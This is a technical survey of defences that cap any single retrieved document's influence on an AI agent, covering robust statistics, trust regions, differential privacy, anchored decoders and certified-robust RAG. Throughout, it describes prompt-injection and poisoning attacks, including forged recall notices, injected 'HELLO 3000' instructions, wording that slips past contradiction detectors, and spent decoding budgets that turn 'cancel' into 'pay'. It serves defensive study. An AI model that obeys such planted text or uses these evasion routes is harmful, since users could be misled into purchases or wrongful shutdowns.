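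### Many dimensions

The problem is worse when each observation has many coordinates, as a document's embedding does. If we take the median of each coordinate separately, the worst total error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, because the same bad points can be extreme in every coordinate at once. With 10% bad data, a worst error of 0.14 in one dimension becomes 4.4 in 1,000 dimensions.

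An attacker can shift the mean of high-dimensional data even if each point's distance from the centre is checked. In 1,000 dimensions, a genuine point with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate typically lies about 32 units from the centre. If an attacker puts 10% of the points at that distance, all in one direction, the mean shifts by about 3.2, although no point is unusually far away. John Tukey's generalised median avoids a bias that grows with the number of dimensions, but the time needed to compute it rises exponentially with that number.

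Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues found a practical way around this in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Their filtering method relies on the attacker's cluster increasing the variance, which in the example rises from 1 to about 91 along the attacked direction. In the version that Loh describes, the algorithm gives every point equal weight, computes the weighted mean, and finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is about what uncorrupted data would produce, it returns the mean. Otherwise it reduces each point's weight according to its squared distance from the mean along that direction, drops the most extreme point entirely, and repeats the process with the new weights. For normal data with known variances, the remaining error is on the order of e√log(1/e), which does not grow with the dimension.

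The theory needed some work before it was useful. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases, but a less conservative version handled hundreds of dimensions. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes faster, later algorithms whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data. Related methods combine updates from many machines training a model together.

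Filtering is much less suited to an agent reading ten pages. The number of observations filtering needs grows slightly faster than the number of dimensions, so embeddings with 1,000 coordinates require thousands of documents. Filtering might help clean a large collection, but it could not reliably find one bad page in a set of search results.

### Robust Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating has the same weakness as the mean if it assumes normal errors. In that model, a price r dollars away from a candidate value pulls the estimate towards itself with a force proportional to r. The traditional remedy is a likelihood with heavier tails, meaning one that expects a wildly wrong report now and then. Under the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, the pull is

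2r / (1 + r²)

if the scale is $1. A price 50 cents away has a pull of 0.8, but the $1,000 price, about $990 away, has a pull of only 0.002. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan showed in the 1970s that the result depends on whether the prior or the source's errors have the heavier tails. If the errors do, the reasoner ends up ignoring an extreme report. If the prior does, the reasoner gives up the prior and follows the report.

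A more general method replaces the likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, update through a loss function, which scores how badly each candidate value θ fits each observation:

new belief in θ ∝ prior belief in θ × exp(−w × total loss at θ)

Here w sets the weight of the data against the prior. If w is 1 and the loss is the negative log of the true likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. Huber's loss instead grows with the square of the residual up to k and linearly beyond k, so no observation's pull exceeds k. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) proves that an observation's influence on the resulting distribution can be bounded only if its pull is bounded. With an uninformative prior, Huber's loss also gives a breakdown point of one half.

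It is less clear whether the result is still a belief. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) argues that a person should be willing to offer bets at the resulting odds if w is properly calibrated. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* (2026) disagrees. It treats the update as a way of choosing decisions, which amounts to belief updating only for the logarithmic loss. The second view seems safer for an agent that reports probabilities to a user, because probabilities from a capped update may no longer match how often the agent is right.

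Abhik Ghosh and Ayanendranath Basu proposed a loss that reduces the weight of improbable observations smoothly, as *Robust Bayesian approach for reliability prognosis of nondestructive one-shot devices* (2024) recounts. It uses the density power divergence, which replaces an observation's log-likelihood with

(1/α) f(x)^α − (1/(1 + α)) ∫ f(t)^(1+α) dt

where f is the model's density, in the form that *Robust Empirical Bayes Small Area Estimation with Density Power Divergence* (2017) gives. The first term multiplies the observation's ordinary pull by f(x)^α. For normal data with α at 0.5, this factor is 0.78 for a value one standard deviation out and 0.002 for one five standard deviations out, compared with a value at the centre. As α approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary Bayes.

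Tempering, a simpler proposal, raises every likelihood to a fixed power below 1. This reduces influence but doesn't bound it. With a power of one half, a likelihood ratio of 30 becomes 5.5, a million becomes a thousand, and a trillion becomes a million. An attacker who can make a document look extreme enough regains all the influence that tempering removed, while weak evidence from honest sources loses half its weight on the log-odds scale. In the thermostat example, with normal errors and no prior preference for any price, tempering leaves the best estimate at $109 whatever the power and only increases the stated uncertainty. Marusic and colleagues proved that, in large samples, a single tempering weight changes the spread of the final distribution but not its centre. Giving each observation its own weight can change both.

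Bounds can also be too strong. Suppose an agent expects a thermostat to cost about $10, with a normal prior whose standard deviation is $1, and uses Huber's loss with k at $1. If all ten pages list it at $1,000, each contributes a pull of only 1, and the agent's best estimate is $20. This combination of prior and loss protects the agent from an attacker's false prices, but it would also prevent the agent from learning a true price of $1,000 from ten honest shops. Marusic and colleagues show that with a prior whose tails are this thin, the posterior has no breakdown point, because even replacing every observation cannot move it arbitrarily far, and they call this undesirable.

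### Where documents differ from measurements

All of these methods need a scale for judging whether an observation is extreme. Prices have one, since they are all measured in dollars and the other prices show how much variation is normal. Even with numbers, k is hard to choose when the normal amount of variation is unknown. Loh says this problem is much harder in regression, and that the theory is far from complete.

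Text has no such natural scale. Distances between embeddings mostly reflect subject and wording, so "The recall has ended" and "the recall has not ended" may lie close together, while a regulator's notice in legal language could lie far from nine shop pages that agree with it. Attackers already optimise their text to match the expected question, which would make a hostile page look typical. A filter that removed outlying embeddings might therefore discard the regulator's notice and keep the hostile page.

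Likelihood ratios offer a better scale because they measure what a page implies about the claim. But Huber's theorem requires knowing the honest distributions exactly, and nobody knows the probability that an honest author would write a particular page. Counting past examples doesn't give us that probability, because almost every page is unique. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) points out that if raw samples replace the true distributions, the ratio is infinite for anything seen only under one hypothesis and zero for anything seen only under the other, which makes Huber's test meaningless.

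The share of bad data can also be much larger in what the agent reads than in the collection it searches. If a collection of a million pages contains one hostile page, and the search system returns that page as one of ten results, e is 10%. If an attacker plants six pages and all six reach the top ten, most of the evidence is false and even the median fails.

A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by reducing each page to a simple answer, such as "the recall stands", "the recall is over" or "neither". The designer can then estimate how often honest pages give each answer and clip the ratios, as in the notice example. However, if a language model assigns the answers, it has to read the hostile page, and an attacker could inject an instruction telling it which answer to give.

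## Does a limit on the size of each update do the same job?

Huber's test clips each page's likelihood ratio, which nobody knows for ordinary text. A limit on the size of the whole update needs less information. It compares the agent's beliefs before and after the update, and pulls the new belief back if it has moved too far. Engineers already use such limits, called trust regions, when they train AI systems.

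### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The training program runs the current policy for a while, records which actions earned more reward than expected, and makes those actions more probable. Because the records come from the old policy, they don't reliably predict how a very different policy would perform, so an update that looks excellent on the records can ruin the policy.

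Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on this risk:

true performance of the new policy ≥ estimated performance − C × KL

Here KL is the largest divergence KL(old‖new) across all situations, and C is a constant that grows steeply as the system counts rewards further into the future. If every step maximises the right-hand side, performance never falls. But C is so large that the steps would be tiny, so the practical algorithm, TRPO, maximises the estimate while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit. Checking every situation is also impractical, so TRPO limits the average divergence instead, which means the policy can still change a lot in any one situation.

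Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simpler method, PPO. For each recorded action, let r be its new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

Once a good action's r passes 1.2, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. Updates for other actions can still push r past 1.2, so the limit isn't strict. In a test on seven simulated robots, scored so that 0 was an untrained policy and 1 was the best result, PPO averaged 0.82. The same method with no limit averaged −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task.

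### One example can use the whole allowance

Trust regions protect against reading too much into honest data, but they don't limit each example's share of an update. Suppose 99 examples each push a policy one unit north, and a hostile example pushes it 10,000 units east. The combined push points almost due east. Shortening it to one unit doesn't change its direction, so the policy moves about one unit east and a hundredth of a unit north.

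Per-example gradient clipping, a standard part of privacy-preserving training, shortens each push to at most one unit before adding them up. The total is then 99 units north and one unit east. PPO's clip also treats each recorded action separately, but it only limits the benefit of changing that action's own probability, not how hard one record pushes on the parameters that all actions share. A record with an advantage of 10,000 can outweigh 99 records with an advantage of 1 each until its own r reaches 1.2.

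An agent that reads ten pages and then updates once has the same problem. Suppose it starts at 50% that the heater recall is over. Nine honest pages lack the notice, each with the likelihood ratio of 0.71 from the earlier example, and a forged page has a ratio of one million. If the agent limits the total change in log-odds to ln 3, it ends at 75%. If it limits the change from each page to ln 3 instead, the honest pages keep their full weight and it ends at about 12%.

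A designer can avoid this by updating after every page and limiting each update separately. The protection then depends on how the designer measures the size of an update.

### The closest permitted belief

Suppose a rule requires KL(new‖old) to be at most K nats. Many beliefs satisfy it, and a natural choice is the one closest to the answer that Bayes' rule would give, meaning the one with the smallest KL(new‖Bayes). He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, solve the same problem for a language model's next-token probabilities. Adding λ times the constraint to the quantity being minimised and setting the derivative to zero gives

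(1 + λ) ln new = ln Bayes + λ ln old + constant

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two beliefs, in which the Bayesian answer has the power t = 1/(1 + λ) and the old belief has the power 1 − t. The Bayesian answer is itself proportional to the old belief times the likelihood, so the powers of the old belief add up to one:

new ∝ old × likelihood^t, with t between 0 and 1

This is tempering, except that t is no longer fixed. It equals 1 when the full Bayesian update fits within the limit and falls as the evidence becomes more extreme. With K at 0.1 nats, t is about 0.33 for the forged recall notice, which reduces the notice's ratio from 30 to 3.1. The agent's belief that the recall is over then rises from 10% to 26%, instead of to 77%. If the notice had a ratio of one million, t would fall to 0.08 and the belief would still stop at 26%.

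### Improbable claims get through

For a claim that starts at 10% probability, a KL limit of 0.1 nats has almost the same effect as a cap of ln 3 on the change in log-odds. The two limits differ greatly for less probable claims. The table shows how far a single update can raise a claim's probability under each limit.

| Starting probability | KL(new‖old) at most 0.1 | KL(old‖new) at most 0.1 | Log-odds change at most ln 3 |
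|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 71% | 75% |
| 10% | 26% | 28% | 25% |
| 1% | 8% | 13% | 2.9% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 0.0003% |

The reason is visible in the formula for a yes-or-no claim that moves from probability p to probability x:

KL(new‖old) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

The ratio x/p may be enormous, but the formula takes its logarithm and then multiplies by x, which is small. Raising a claim's probability from one in a million to 1.2% multiplies its odds by about 12,000, yet it is an update of only 0.1 nats. Raising it to 50% would take 6.2 nats, so the limit does prevent a complete reversal, but an attacker may not need one. Suppose an agent looks after a company's server and will shut it down if the probability of a break-in exceeds 1%. Under the KL limit, one forged alert could raise that probability from one in a million to above 1%, whereas the log-odds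 cap would hold it to three in a million.

Lowering the KL limit does not solve this. To keep one update from raising a one-in-a-million claim above one in a thousand, the limit has to be about 0.006 nats, and a belief that starts at 50% could then rise only to 55%. The agent would learn very little from an honest page about an open question.

The direction of the divergence matters for beliefs, though it hardly matters for training. TRPO uses KL(old‖new), and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee of improvement also holds in the other direction. KL(old‖new) is weighted by the agent's old beliefs, so a claim it thought nearly impossible barely counts, and one update can raise it to 9.5%. But KL(old‖new) is better at preventing certainty, because it becomes infinite if the new belief rules out anything the old one allowed. With a limit of 0.7 nats,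 KL(new‖old) would let a 50% belief rise to 100%, while KL(old‖new) would stop it at 93%.

Researchers who train language models have noticed the same difference, but they prefer to limit divergence instead of the ratio. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, criticise PPO because its clip blocks a rare token from rising from 0.00001 to 0.001, a ratio of 100, although very little probability has moved. The clip can allow a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. The KL divergence is about 0.004 nats for the rare token's rise and about 0.43 for the common token's fall. Their replacement, DPPO, limits divergence. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes PPO as limiting the relative change in a token's probability and DPPO as limiting the absolute change. PPO's stricter clip on rare tokens slows learning,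 because a model often explores new approaches through them, but strictness about rare outcomes is an advantage for an agent reading hostile pages.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the ratio directly. Statisticians and computer scientists developed it so that they could publish results computed from people's records without revealing much about any one person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

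P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The bound holds for all datasets, records and outputs. At ε = 1, changing one record can raise the probability of an output from one in a million to at most 2.7 in a million. A cap on log-odds updates gives an agent a similar guarantee. If no page can shift the agent's log-odds by more than ln 3, and the agent answers yes with probability equal to its belief and no otherwise, adding a page can at most triple the probability of either answer.

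The randomness is essential. If the agent always gives the more probable answer, a page that moves its belief in an answer from 49% to 51% changes the probability that it gives that answer from 0 to 1, an infinite ratio. Differentially private programs therefore usually limit each record's contribution and then add enough random noise to hide a change as large as that limit.

The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of records an attacker controls. Suppose the attacker changes k records in the clean dataset, one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). For five records at ε = 1, this factor is e^5, or about 148, so an output with a one-in-a-million probability could reach about 0.015%.

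KL limits do not add up this way. If each page can trigger an update of up to 0.1 nats, five hostile pages can raise the agent's probability for a claim from one in a million to 1.2%, then 9%, 24%, 44% and finally 66%. Under the ln 3 cap, the same five pages could raise it only to about 0.02%.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used differential privacy to defend against poisoned training data. They measured the attack by a score the attacker wants to lower, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. They proved that an attacker who changes k records cannot reduce the average score below e^(−kε) × J, where J is the average score on clean data. Cutting the score by a factor of 1,000 takes at least 7 records at ε = 1, or 70 at ε = 0.1. The result holds even if the attacker knows all the data and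 the learning method, as long as the random noise stays secret. A common weaker definition of differential privacy adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, and under that definition the theory no longer rules out an attacker who reduces the score to zero.

Ma and Zhu's group also built attacks on two kinds of private learner, and these attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records. They still did less damage than the theoretical bound allows, and the group could not tell whether the defence is stronger than the bound implies or whether better attacks exist. The group's proofs cover training records, but an agent encounters hostile text after training. Differentially private retrieval applies the same idea to fetched documents, and some decoders apply similar bounds to the model's output.

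### Decoders that stay close to a reference

A decoder is the program that turns a model's probabilities into text, one token at a time. Several recent decoders compare a capable model with a more trusted reference and limit how far the output may depart from the reference. Their designers were mostly concerned with dangers other than hostile documents.

Anchored Decoding addresses the risk that a capable model will reproduce copyrighted books it may have memorised. Its reference is a small model trained only on openly licensed text. For each token, the decoder calculates the geometric mean described above, moving as close to the capable model as a KL allowance permits. In one test, He and colleagues paired a reference of 1.8 billion parameters with Llama 3.1 70B. At settings that removed at least 75% of the measured gap in copying between the two models, the share of factual claims that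 were correct reached 53%, compared with 9% for the reference alone. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted to keep a chatbot on its subject, for example health advice, even when a user tries to trick it. Their method, VALID, uses a guide model trained only on text about that subject. The main model writes an answer y of N tokens, and VALID accepts it only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's. If VALID rejects T answers in a row, the system declines to reply. For every possible prompt, this guarantees

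probability of answering y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × (guide's probability of y)

The guide never receives the prompt, so no prompt wording can corrupt it. But the certificate covers only one exact answer at a time. An attacker who doesn't need the answer in exact words could benefit from any of thousands of variants, and their probabilities add up.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) limits updates to protect privacy. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a large model in the cloud receives only a public version of the task. The device starts from the cloud's token probabilities and shifts them towards what the document supports. A leakage ledger records the KL divergence of each shift, and the shifting stops once the answer's budget is used up. With a budget of 4 nats, someone trying to guess a random six-digit code from the answer succeeds with probability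 at most 0.34, compared with one in a million for a blind guess. The proof of this bound uses the same yes-or-no formula as the belief example.

Their experiments show how much such budgets reduce accuracy. On school maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, that model alone solved about 2%, and the small local model alone solved 41%. With no budget limit, the two together solved 83%, using an average of 72 nats per answer. With a budget of 16 nats, they did no better than the cloud model alone. In a separate run, a budget of 64 nats recovered about two-thirds of the benefit.

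### Turning them against hostile documents

The same mathematics applies directly if the untrusted document takes the place of the memorised book or private file, because a bound on how much an answer reveals about a document is also a bound on how much the document changed the answer. In Anchored Decoding, however, both models read the same prompt, so a hostile page in that prompt could influence the reference too. The reference would have to read the user's request without the page. VALID's guide does not receive even the request, so it would give a low probability to any particular price or order number, including the correct one.

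Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, tested their decoder directly against injected instructions, although they designed it mainly for private documents. For each token, they run the model once with the suspect passage and once without it. They then mix the two sets of probabilities, giving the run with the passage as much weight as the limit allows. Their limit uses Rényi divergence of order 2, which penalises large ratios more heavily than KL:

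D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σ P(x)² / Q(x)

A limit of 1 on this measure lets a token's probability rise from one in a million to about one in 760. A KL limit of 1 nat would let it rise to almost one in 10.

The test combined 100 HotpotQA questions with ten injected instructions, each telling Qwen 2.5 7B to repeat a phrase such as "HELLO 3000". Without a defence, the model repeated the phrase word for word in 51.2% of cases.

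| Limit per token | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.01 or 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 12.8% |
| 100 | 51.9% |
| No defence | 51.2% |

This is good evidence that a tight limit can stop an instruction to repeat a set phrase from working. But the experimenters knew which passage was hostile and removed only that one to make the reference. They did not report whether the answers to the questions stayed correct, and did not test false facts.

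### Long outputs and short decisions

Per-token limits add up over an answer. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence of the whole text is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. He and colleagues tested allowances from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, so the total allowances ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. Even 20 nats is enough to make an output certain when its probability under the reference is one in 485 million. DP-Fusion's guarantee weakens in the same way. With one suspect passage, a limit of 1 per token, 100 tokens and δ at 0.001, the formula of Thareja and colleagues gives an ε of about 207, which rules out practically nothing. The 0% success rate at that setting is therefore an experimental result that the proof doesn't guarantee.

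Saving up unused allowance makes short, dangerous outputs harder to prevent. Anchored Decoding carries over unused allowance from tokens on which the two models agree, which improves the writing. At 0.1 nats per token, 99 harmless tokens could leave 10 nats for the hundredth. That would let the probability of a one-in-a-million token rise to about 76%, and in an agent's output that token might be "pay" instead of "cancel". A separate, smaller allowance for tool calls would help, because the agent could then not use allowance saved from its prose to make a payment.

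A document can also need a far larger budget to be useful than an attacker needs. The maths answers used 72 nats on average because the model had to bring in many numbers the reference did not have. Fully determining a choice between two options that are equally likely under the reference takes only 0.69 nats. Yuan et al. also note that their KL guarantee is an average and gives weaker protection than differential privacy. In tests by He et al., a version of Anchored Decoding that limits the worst-case ratio gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

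### Keeping the reference clean

The reference does not read the hostile page, but in all the token-by-token decoders it does read the answer so far. If the page gets the agent to write "The recall is over, so", the reference will probably also continue with a purchase. The two distributions then agree, and the remaining tokens add almost nothing to the total. The total still includes the contribution from the original false statement, but a limit on each later token no longer helps prevent the purchase. The problem grows over several steps, because the hostile page may also influence which pages the agent opens next. Those pages would have to stay out of the reference's context too, or at least out of the context of any reference used to approve a payment.

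Getting access to the model's probabilities is a practical obstacle. Yuan and colleagues report that commercial services offer only some of the features their protocol requires. A company that runs an open-weight model can use those features now, but one that rents a closed model may not be able to.

When every page is untrusted, the reference is based only on the user's question and the model's training. That training may not cover last week's recall, so a tight limit keeps out the true notice along with the forged one. DP-Fusion's version for several documents runs the model separately on each document and averages the results. With ten pages, this takes eleven runs per token. No run can combine facts from different pages, so the system could miss a recall if one page lists the affected batch numbers and another gives the batch number of the user's heater.

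## How can a system that answers from retrieved documents limit each one's vote?

A system can run the model on each document separately and count the answers, instead of averaging the token probabilities from those runs as DP-Fusion does. Each document then gets one vote, however persuasive its text is, and nobody has to estimate a likelihood ratio or choose a limit in nats.

### One passage, one vote

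*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group, and asks the model the question once per group, with only that group's text in the context. The model answers "I don't know" if the text contains nothing relevant. A hostile passage can change its own group's answer to anything, but it can't affect the other answers because the model produces them without reading it.

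For a multiple-choice question, the system then takes a majority vote. Suppose ten honest pages give seven votes for "the recall stands", one for "the recall is over" (from a page with a mistake) and two for "I don't know". An attacker who replaces one page can move one vote from the right answer to the wrong one, which narrows the lead by two. After two replacements, the right answer still has at least five votes and the wrong one has at most three. Three replacements could produce a tie at four votes each.

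In general, a lead of more than 2k votes survives any k replacements. This holds no matter what the hostile pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A proof that the output stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a stated number of inputs is called certified robustness.

Most of Xiang and colleagues' results concern an attacker who adds pages instead of replacing chosen ones. Added pages push the lowest-ranked pages out of the top ten, so the attacker cannot choose which honest votes to remove. The proof holds when the right answer's lead among the remaining honest votes is larger than the number of added pages. If three added pages push out the mistaken page and the two that gave no answer, the right answer wins 7 to 3, but if they push out three correct pages, the vote is tied.

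Computing the certificate requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so it is a way to score a defence on a test set. An operator who sees a vote of 7 to 1 doesn't know whether some of those votes came from hostile pages. But if at most two of the ten pages are hostile, the same arithmetic shows that replacing them with honest pages would not have changed the answer. The answer could still be wrong, because honest pages can contain errors.

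### Counting votes in free text

Open questions are harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways of combining such answers. One extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count. In tests on short answers, RobustRAG kept a keyword if its count reached 3, or 20% of the number of passages that produced an answer, whichever was lower. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

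To certify a question, the system sorts the keywords into those that will survive whatever the attacker does, those that can't survive, and those whose survival the attacker controls. It runs the model on every combination the attacker could produce and certifies the question only if every answer is correct. If the attacker controls the survival of more than 15 keywords, the system counts the question as a failure.

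The 20% rule is weaker when few passages are relevant. A keyword needs two votes if all ten passages give an answer but only one if five do, so a single hostile passage can then put any keyword into the final prompt. Keywords also work better for names than for yes-or-no statements, since "recall" and "ended" both occur in "the recall has not ended".

The other method works token by token. The system adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give each possible next token. No probability exceeds 1, so one hostile passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the honest passages give "stands" a total of 6.5 and "over" a total of 1.2, the hostile passage can raise "over" only to 2.2. If the leading token is ahead by no more than a chosen margin, the system ignores the passages and uses the token the model would predict without them.

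With a margin above zero, an attacker may be able to decide whether the system uses the leading token or the one predicted without passages. The proof therefore follows both continuations, then both continuations of each of those, until it has a tree of every answer the attacker could cause. The decoders described earlier were weak here because their reference model read the beginning of an answer that a hostile page might already have corrupted. Xiang and colleagues' proof succeeds only if it covers every such beginning.

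### What RobustRAG achieved

Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three test sets and retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search. Two of the sets are the multiple-choice and open versions of RealtimeQA, which covers current events. The third is Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google. The table gives the range across two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and across both ways of combining open answers.

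| Test set | Correct with no attack | Certified correct with one hostile passage in ten |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, open answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

With 100 questions, sampling error alone is up to about five points. The certified figure is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and the defence did much better against the attacks the team tried. On the open version of RealtimeQA, Mistral with keyword counting answered 72% of questions correctly under attack, although only 38% were certified. A cleverer attacker might lower the 72%, but not below 38% on those questions.

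Without a defence, injected instructions succeeded against Llama 2 in more than 90% of cases on all three open tasks (the third was writing short biographies). With RobustRAG, they succeeded in at most 12%. Across both models and both kinds of attack (injected instructions and false facts), success rates fell from 37–100% to at most 15%. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG. The increase is less than tenfold because each of the ten runs reads only one passage.

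Larger groups give the model more passages in each run but leave fewer votes. With groups of three, Mistral's seven-point loss of accuracy on RealtimeQA disappeared. But ten passages then provide only four votes, and one hostile passage spoils a quarter of them.

These models date from 2023, and current ones resist injected instructions far better without any voting, so the drop from 90% overstates what RobustRAG would add today. The vote's guarantee doesn't depend on the model's resistance. Two later papers retested the keyword method. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA and found that one hostile passage lowered accuracy from 71% to between 68% and 70% with the method, and from 77% to between 49% and 64% without a defence. Three of that paper's six authors had also worked on RobustRAG, so *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a more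 independent check. In its tests with Mistral 7B and one poisoned passage in eight, RobustRAG reduced attack success from 46% to 9% on Natural Questions, but only from 48% to 24% on the multi-document questions of HotpotQA.

### Finding the largest group that agrees

Keywords lose much of what the passages contained. In Shen and colleagues' tests on biographies, RobustRAG with GPT-4o-mini scored 61 out of 100 for quality when there was no attack, while ordinary RAG scored 81. Their system, ReliabilityRAG, uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust, then gives the model those documents in full.

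The system first answers the question from each document alone and drops documents that yield "I don't know". A small language model trained to detect contradictions then compares every pair of answers, and the system looks for the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets tie, it prefers the one containing the highest-ranked document, then the next highest, and so on. For example, if the first and fourth of four pages report that the recall stands and the second and third report that it is over, the system chooses the first and fourth.

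The time needed to find the largest set can double with each added document. But search systems usually pass on 20 documents or fewer, which gives at most about a million possible sets, and a computer can check those in milliseconds. In tests with ten documents and Mistral 7B, finding the set took less than a millisecond. The whole process took 0.61 seconds per question instead of 0.17, mostly because of the time spent generating the separate answers.

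Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction detector never errs and fewer than half of the documents are hostile, the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other consists of exactly the honest ones. The proof assumes that honest documents never contradict each other and that every hostile document contradicts every honest one.

The other theorem allows for errors. Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the detector wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a hostile answer. If at most a fifth of the documents are hostile and

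ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < [(1 − μ)m − 1] / [2.718 (1 + δ) m]

for some μ between 0 and 1/2 and some δ between 0 and 1, the chance that a hostile document gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With 20 documents, four of them hostile, and μ at 1/4, the detector may raise a false alarm on fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs and miss fewer than about 25% of real contradictions. The detector that Shen and colleagues used has an overall accuracy of 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those are not the two error rates in the theorem, but they make it doubtful that the detector meets the limit on false alarms.

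Since the theorem applies only to large numbers of documents, Shen and colleagues simulated smaller sets, using a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that missed 20% or 40% of contradictions. Hostile documents almost never got through until they made up about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty. Both the theorem and the simulations assume that errors in different comparisons are independent, but an attacker who finds wording that the detector misjudges could get past all the comparisons at once.

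Shen and colleagues tried one such attack, in which the hostile document makes the model answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. The detector rarely treats this as contradicting A. The hostile document, ranked first of 50, got into the final set for 72% of questions instead of 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A once it had also read the other documents.

The next table shows their results with GPT-4o-mini, ten documents and one injected instruction. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are scores out of 100.

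| System | RealtimeQA, no attack | Hostile document ranked first | Ranked tenth | Biographies, no attack | Ranked first | Ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The differences between the two defences on RealtimeQA are within the noise for 100 questions, but the difference on biographies is large. ReliabilityRAG gives up the cap to gain this advantage, so nothing limits the effect of a hostile document once it passes the selection and enters the context beside the honest ones. Such a document could seem harmless when the model reads it alone but mislead the model when other documents are present. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this case. A page could also pass by answering the question correctly while giving false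 information about something else, such as which shop sells a safe replacement.

For larger collections, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs of documents, favouring high-ranked ones, answers from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. According to Shen and colleagues' formula, this fails at most about 2% of the time if hostile documents hold 10% of the total weight. In their set-up with 50 documents, the first-ranked one has almost exactly 10% of the weight. But in the test just described, a hostile document in first place reached the final set for 61% of questions even without the "A or B" trick, and accuracy fell to 55%, from 72% with no attack. They point out that many honest documents were irrelevant and dropped out, which left the hostile one with much more than 10% of the weight. A hostile document in last place reached the final set for only 0.8%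 of questions.

### Voting by position in embedding space

Tan and colleagues' PRA-RAG looks for agreement among the documents' embeddings, so it needs no separate answers. With eight retrieved passages, it forms all 56 sets of three and represents each set by its passages' embeddings joined end to end. For each set, it finds the distance within which more than half of the other sets lie, and it picks the set with the shortest such distance. It then averages the embeddings of that set's three passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and gives the model this average in place of the text.

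The method requires most of the sets to be free of hostile passages. With one hostile passage in eight, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but a second reduces that to 20 and the guarantee no longer holds. A vote among single passages could withstand three hostile ones in eight if the five honest ones agreed, so using sets of three makes the system easier to overwhelm. Tan and colleagues' main tests used one hostile passage.

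PRA-RAG's certificate also proves less than RobustRAG's. It limits how far an attack can turn the chosen set's embedding, but does not show that the answer stays correct. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the average limit was between 69 and 82 degrees, depending on the attack. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero, so the certificate allows a very large change in content. Tan and colleagues can show that the chosen set is clean only by assuming that every set with a hostile passage lies some distance from most clean ones. An attacker could try to make that assumption false by writing "the recall has ended" in the style of the honest pages.

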